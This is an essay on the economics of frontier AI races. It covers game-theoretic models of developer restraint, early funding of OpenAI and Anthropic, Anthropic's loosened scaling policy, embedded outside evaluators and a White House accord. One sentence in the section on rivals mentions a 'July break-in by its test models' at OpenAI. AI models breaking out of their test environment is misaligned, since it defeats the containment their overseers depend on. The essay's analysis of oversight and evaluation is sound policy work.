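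The 75% also applies to a whole industry, whereas p_r applies to one developer. If three companies contribute equally and independently to a 75% risk, each has a 37% chance of causing the catastrophe. If the total is 25%, each has a 9% chance. When a disaster caused by one company ruins them all, each company is much more likely to be ruined than to cause the ruin. The race model uses one number for both probabilities.

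However, a company could face a high p_r even if the forecasters' risk is small, because p_r uses a broader definition of disaster. A failed product that bankrupts its maker counts towards p_r, but hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe for humanity.

Turning any of these estimates into p_r would require many more assumptions, but a funder that counts outsiders' losses may not need to. Even at a risk of 5%, precautions are worthwhile if outsiders would lose more than 2.8 times the value of the prize in a disaster. Anyone thinking of human extinction would presumably put the loss far higher than that.

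### The same race at a lower risk

Gan repeats the main calculation with a 25% risk of disaster at full speed instead of 75%. Three companies race as before, and a common rule would again set one pace for all of them.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Computing power for research under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Research share if speed didn't help a company win the prize | 0.33% | 5.2% |
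| Research share if each company counted all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Part of the excess risk due to the contest for the prize | 65% | 44% |

The companies race for two reasons. Speed improves their odds of winning the prize, and each company counts only its own losses from the danger it adds, which are a third of the total. How much each reason explains depends on which one Gan removes first, so the last row averages the results from the two orders.

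At the lower risk, a shared rule cuts the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, but it is still worth having. In Han and colleagues' race model, a risk of 25% would be low enough to justify skipping precautions. The models differ mainly in how much companies lose by a delay. In Gan's model, companies that all wait together lose only 0.25% a month to discounting, because the prize will still be there, while in Han and colleagues' model slower development earns fewer points in every round.

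At a 25% risk, the companies' disregard for each other's losses accounts for more than half of the excess risk on average. Speeding up a cautious company may change who wins, but it doesn't make the others take into account the harm they do. Making companies liable for that harm would address this disregard more directly.

Gan adjusts the contest in each case so that racing companies choose to spend 50% of their computing power on research, so the table can't show whether companies slow down when the danger is greater. But Gan's equations imply that they would. At a 75% risk, a company that delays by a month raises the chance of survival by about 2.8%, which just offsets what it loses by waiting. At 25%, the same delay adds only about 0.6%, so the company would want to speed up if the contest were as fierce as in the 75% case.

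### Do developers slow down when the danger is greater?

If developers respond to danger, a funder could make the race safer just by paying for better evidence about that danger. Two recent models lead to opposite conclusions about whether this would work.

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that enough danger rules out a permanent race. Each of their two firms earns profits that grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Disaster strikes at a rate λ once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If λ is constant, there are three cases:

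| Rate of disaster | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only restraint |

The cutoffs come from what the firms gain by racing ahead of safety research. If both speed up, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress takes away part of the gain. If one firm speeds up while its rival's behaviour stays the same, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. When the risk of disaster is above that level, even a leader facing a rival that always races does better by holding back for a while, since the leader controls how dangerous the most advanced system is until the rival catches up.

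In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9. If the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, it earns 0.3448 for each unit of its starting profit by racing and 0.3396 by holding back first. It therefore races to earn about 1.5% more, although both firms would earn more if they could both hold back.

Once safety research is too far behind, even a high rate of disaster doesn't stop the leader, because the research would take too long to catch up.

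David Tan reaches a much gloomier conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two developers decide when to deploy an AI worth V. Deployment costs I and goes well with probability π. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both developers C. (Tan calls this loss D, which here already stands for harm to outsiders.) If the developer that deploys second gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are:

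$$\text{First: } (1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)C-I \qquad \text{Second: } S\pi V-(1-\pi)C$$

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)C, is the same in both. It cancels out when a developer compares them, so being first is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

For example, let I be 10, π be one half and S be zero. A developer deploys as soon as the AI is worth more than 20, whether it would lose nothing or 1,000 in a catastrophe. With a loss of 1,000, deploying an AI worth 100 has an expected payoff of −460, but the developer still deploys because letting its competitor go first has an expected payoff of −500.

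In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe cancels out, so evidence that it would be worse has no effect on deployment. Its probability still matters. If the chance of success falls from one half to one tenth, the AI has to be worth 100 instead of 20 before anyone deploys it, because the prize is less likely to arrive. Evidence that a catastrophe is more likely may therefore delay deployment.

Evidence that a catastrophe would be worse than developers thought can even speed up the race if each developer believes it is the safer one. Suppose a developer gives itself a 50% chance of success and its competitor 40%. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 50, the developer deploys once the AI is worth 10 instead of waiting until it is worth 20. If the loss would be 100, it deploys however little the AI is worth. Tan argues that a limited disaster might therefore speed up the race instead of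 serving as a warning. A foundation that backs a company because the company fears catastrophe and trusts only itself should take this possibility seriously.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether waiting reduces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can slow down at any time, its rival sees this and can respond, and a pause by the leader lowers the danger for both. In Tan's model, deployment is irreversible, and a developer that waits expects its competitor to deploy at the same moment with the same chance of catastrophe. If nobody deployed while it waited, the developer would compare its payoff from deploying with zero, and the loss of 1,000 would deter it until the AI was worth 1,020.

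Tan gives the same explanation for the more hopeful result of a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, but the players choose before the race begins.

Greater danger also has to lower the right payoffs to change a country's choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catastrophic risks make racing contrary to every country's interests. In their example, a country gets 3 if neither side races, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only the other side races. Because of the risks, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice whatever the other side does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Their case therefore depends on influencing whether the other side races, through cooperation or deterrence. Danger would change the choice if it lowered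 the payoff from racing alone below 3, or the payoff when both race below 0. They acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, which could push the payoff when both race below 0, but they leave this out of their figures.

The limited experimental evidence doesn't suggest that people adjust their caution closely to the level of risk. Players in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han were no more careful at a 90% risk than at 60%. A funder should probably not count on risk estimates alone to slow anyone down. The estimates are more useful for deciding whether to help than for persuading developers.

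### Early race or late race?

A funder may also not know whether the final prize is near. In *To Regulate or Not*, most developers facing a 0.6 risk of disaster skip precautions in a short race but take them without help in a long one. Han and colleagues don't say what a regulator should do if it can't find out which kind of race it faces.

The table shows how developers' earnings change in both races when the funder's help makes everyone safe. The late-race figures use an assumed 0.1 chance of exposure per round. Like the earlier calculations, these extend the model of Han and colleagues.

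| Risk | Early race | Late race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −26% | −44% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +1% |
| 0.85 | No change | No change |

In the late race, the funder has almost nothing to gain at any of these risk levels and a lot to lose at the lowest. If the funder counts only developers' earnings and doesn't know which race it is in, unconditional help is a poor bet.

A better choice is to support a voluntary agreement such as the safety pledge described earlier. Signing is worthwhile when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, whether the money comes from the prize or from sales. As long as inspections and penalties deter cheating, the funder can let the developers judge the risk and the length of the race. They will ignore harm to outsiders, but the funder can correct for that with a bonus. In the early race at a risk of 0.1, just over 17.5 points a round would make signing worthwhile,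 compared with more than 85 to keep developers acting safely without an agreement.

A funder could also pay outside evaluators to examine what companies have built but not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if firms discover each other's progress quickly enough, because a firm that can race in secret for a long time builds a lead its rival can't undo. When the danger is low, restraint fails even if firms discover progress quickly, and when it is high enough, restraint can last even if they discover it slowly. Better monitoring therefore never makes restraint harder to sustain in their model, so the funder doesn't need to know how high the danger is. Tan is less optimistic about monitoring near the end of a race, when a developer that sees its competitor about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

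If the funder pays developers directly, it can limit the harm from a mistake by committing the money for short periods. When the risk of disaster is 0.1, developers go back to skipping precautions once the payments stop, so a funder that learns it was wrong can undo the damage.

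## What happened when backers supported safety-minded developers?

People worried about AI risk gave early money to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies now compete fiercely. OpenAI has promised to match the outside scrutiny that Anthropic accepts, but Anthropic has loosened its rules to avoid falling behind. Nobody can tell how the race would have gone without the early money.

### Who paid for what

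In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) warns that the size may surprise readers, because the foundation had given much less to groups that studied AI risk without building frontier systems. Its page on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, and its page on the *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) records one of just under $2 million.

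Anthropic raised far more, but from investors. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the simulations of funding and acceleration. In 2022 Anthropic announced another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The company had about 40 employees at the time.

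| Recipient | What the money supported | Main backer | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A frontier developer | Open Philanthropy | 2017 | $30 million |
| Anthropic | A frontier developer | Jaan Tallinn and other investors | 2021 | $124 million |
| Anthropic | A frontier developer | Sam Bankman-Fried and other investors | 2022 | $580 million |
| LawZero | A safety laboratory outside the race | Several donors | 2025 | About $30 million |
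| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Safety research | Open Philanthropy | 2017 | $3.75 million |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Research on AI risk | Open Philanthropy | 2017 | $2 million |

These sums are tiny compared with what the industry spends now. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) totals the four companies' planned capital spending for the year. Not all of it is for frontier AI, but at that rate the four would spend as much as OpenAI's whole grant in 22 minutes and as much as both of Anthropic's early rounds in eight and a half hours.

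Some projects that received backing do not take customers or prizes from the leading companies, so they don't show whether a cautious competitor makes a race safer. One is LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to develop AI that can explain and predict but not act on its own. Another is Apertus, a public model promoted mainly for its openness, which two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the same year. A third is the AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum set up in 2023 to pay for research, with a little over $10 million from companies and donors.

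Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are more ambitious. Several governments would jointly fund one laboratory, as European states have done for particle physics since 1954. If that laboratory worked at the frontier under binding safety rules, it would be like the cautious public entrant in the economic models. No such laboratory competes with the leading companies today, and no international body appears to fund a frontier developer.

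Governments considering funding frontier AI may also prioritize speed over caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 report in which a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. The foundation offered general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Going by the models of unrestricted money, a developer may well spend such a grant on speed. Open Philanthropy hoped instead to influence OpenAI through a partnership, and said it expected most of the benefit to come from that partnership. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, oversee safety and governance with one other board member, and visit about once a week.

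The foundation reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, an organisation that built it would have far more influence than one that only studied the risks. That was a good forecast of OpenAI's importance. Whether the board seat made OpenAI any safer is much harder to say. Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did, which was the right question, but nobody outside can easily answer it. Karnofsky later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the seat was meant to help with governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. The exchange appears in a forum discussion, *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*

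The influence was also temporary. Karnofsky had left the board by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the foundation had a say only while OpenAI was small, before the race became intense. A funder that wants to affect a developer's behaviour near the end of the race would have to negotiate rights that continue after its funding stops.

The grant also shows how informally backers can choose a recipient. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI's leaders seemed to share its values. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This isn't sinister, and people who know each other well may judge character better than strangers can. But an agency spending public money couldn't choose a recipient that way.

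### Why Anthropic works at the frontier

Dario and Daniela Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, which started in early 2021. In its two funding announcements, Anthropic said that the money would pay for research on making AI reliable and steerable, and that this research needed large models and a lot of computing power. Neither announcement mentions a safety condition the company had to meet. Investors may have attached conditions privately, but unlike a foundation making a grant, a shareholder also profits when a company grows fast.

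Shares can also pass to investors with different aims. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate later sold its stake in Anthropic. The buyers had no obligation to share Bankman-Fried's reasons for investing, whatever those were.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how well these methods work as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, studying them directly will provide the most convincing evidence. The company admitted to a difficult trade-off, since its research might speed up a dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying only systems far behind the frontier.

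Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint didn't stop the public race from starting, but it may have delayed the race by some months.

People disagree about how close to the front of the field Anthropic meant to be. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalls an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at the very front, so as not to make the race worse. The reader feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding each other up anyway. A later critic, in *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, claims that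 Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only second-best models, and that it later released models it described as advancing the frontier without clearly admitting to a change of policy. These are accounts of private conversations, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, some backers funded Anthropic expecting it to stay just behind the leading developers, and it instead became one of them.

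### Did rivals follow Anthropic?

The case for Anthropic's influence is strongest on outside evaluators. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders employee-like access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the proposal without waiting for other companies.

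OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that it was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). In October, six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) adds that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and details of how some models are built.

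OpenAI seems to have followed a more cautious developer's example, but it also had other reasons to act after the July break-in by its test models and the open letter from staff across the industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that pacing had already been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Embarrassment and public pressure could have led OpenAI to make the same promise without that example, perhaps a little later.

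Amodei's theory of influence works mainly through reputation, whereas developers in the simulations copy a neighbour because it earns more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his theory a "Race to the Top" and says that it does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. When a recruit turns down other companies for Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell those companies why. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

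He has an obvious interest in believing this, and he gives no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, likes the mechanism, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he points out that candidates may praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

If a cautious company influences its rivals mainly through its reputation, the case for speeding it up is weaker. Amodei writes that leading the field increases this influence but also speeds up everybody else, and that a company that isn't in the lead still has some influence. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to try to lead. He thinks Anthropic's example draws rivals into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for better practices, and that the practices are not nearly good enough to make up for it. A funder who agreed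 with him would help a cautious company attract good staff and publish its methods, but wouldn't pay for it to get ahead.

Not everyone followed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had already held back one of its own models, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Rivals did match the commitment to let evaluators in, which is inconvenient and reduces a company's privacy but does not make it fall behind in the race.

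### Did the race change Anthropic?

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, planned in 2023, Anthropic promised to develop models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

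This is what one would expect if competition had made Anthropic less cautious. The company also had more to lose by then. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put its annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November, so public shareholders can now sell if it falls behind.

If Anthropic feels free under its new policy to carry on without adequate safeguards because it has no clear lead, outsiders could remove that excuse by helping it gain one. This fits the models in which a long lead makes a developer safer and a short one doesn't. But it would be a very expensive way to restore a promise that the company once made for free, and the company could rewrite the policy again.

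Some later events don't fit the gloomier reading. On 30 November Amodei announced two delays, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that it had allowed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

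Amodei recommends a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the company's voluntary wait of 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the voluntary version almost worthless. He supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach the level he worries about. Six voluntary waits would total 12 weeks, while six compulsory ones would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk.

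Other critics doubt that outsiders can check either delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a technology blogger's commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The company released new models in September and again ten days before its shares began trading. But the blogger reports that in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month, and concludes that something probably was postponed. Earlier in the year the company had held back a model called Mythos for about four months. Amodei says it probably lost a good part of its lead as a result.

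Anthropic has made some real sacrifices for safety, but it has also given up its most demanding promise. There is evidence for both a favorable and an unfavorable reading of its record, and nobody can test either by checking what would have happened over the past five years without Tallinn's or Bankman-Fried's money. Other investors might have funded the company instead, or the same researchers might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or just faster. Because Anthropic is a single case, even a precise record of what its rivals copied couldn't show whether the race is safer than it would have been.

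### An accord without a speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence spread some of the same practices further. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each of the six signatories is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team make sure these controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

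The accord sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find, and puts no limit on speed. In Li Gan's illustrative model, the best common rule for three racing companies would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. Even a milder rule that delayed arrival by no more than a year would, in the model, cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47% if all three companies accepted it.

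Amodei, who heads the best-funded attempt at a safety-minded developer, now wants something similar in law. His proposed principles for legislation cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on both how fast AI can improve itself and the overall pace. He says legal obstacles prevent companies from arranging some kinds of coordination by themselves, and Gan notes that even regular meetings about standards may raise concerns under competition law. Amodei is therefore asking governments for a common rule, since his company's example hasn't been enough.

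### What an international body would need

An international body that wanted to pay developers to be cautious would need far more money than any foundation has yet given. If a delay cost Anthropic 1% of a year's revenue at the July rate, compensation would come to $650 million, more than 20 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. CERN, which many people take as the model for an international laboratory, has an annual budget of somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs, which is less than two weeks of Anthropic's revenue.

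The body would also need a way to test which developers are cautious without relying on friendship or reputation. Embedded evaluators are the best candidates to run that test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they need expertise in how evaluations go wrong and shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. The aim is for them to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. Mowshowitz thinks their access has already fallen short of the original promise, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect and finds the arrangement expensive and annoying.

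If backers lack good access, a recipient could look cautious while giving up little. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but none of what it would acquire later, to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. A participant in the forum discussion about funding AI labs pointed out that the computing power used in training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate for four years, the pledged amount would be about 0.06% of its total in 2027. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI didn't keep even this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

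The other promises that companies have made have loopholes of their own:

| Promise | How a company could keep it cheaply | What a funder would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| A share of computing power for safety | Tie the share to today's total, or relabel other work as safety | Current use of computing power, project by project |
| A delay before training | Claim an earlier start date that it never intended to meet | The training schedule, lodged with the funder in advance |
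| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | Describe the research as safety work, which Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts | Records of what the model worked on during the wait |
| Published risk reports | Write one version for the funder and run the company by another | Internal documents and decisions |
| Outside evaluators | Classify awkward findings as trade secrets | A list of everything withheld, with reasons |

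The worry about risk reports is plausible. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with a Californian law and kept its own scaling policy as well. He suspects that a company that wanted to game a required report could do so without much difficulty.

The conditions would also have to last. A funder has the most influence while a company still needs its money, usually years before the company's models become dangerous. An international body could instead pay in stages, after evaluators had confirmed each delay. It could also require recipients to report their delays in documents for which their directors are legally liable, as Anthropic did in its prospectus. Above all, it would have to forbid recipients from rewriting their safety policies while they held its money, or at least make them repay it if they did.

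Finally, its members would have to agree on which companies to fund. Most of the leading ones are American, so other countries would be subsidising a foreign industry, and China would be paying its rivals. Amodei supports export controls on advanced chips and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so Anthropic might well refuse money from a body that included China. The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which requires much less cooperation than a joint budget.

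A smaller group of countries could start with the evaluators. Six evaluators working on-site at a company cost very little compared with its computing bill, and someone other than the company should pay them.
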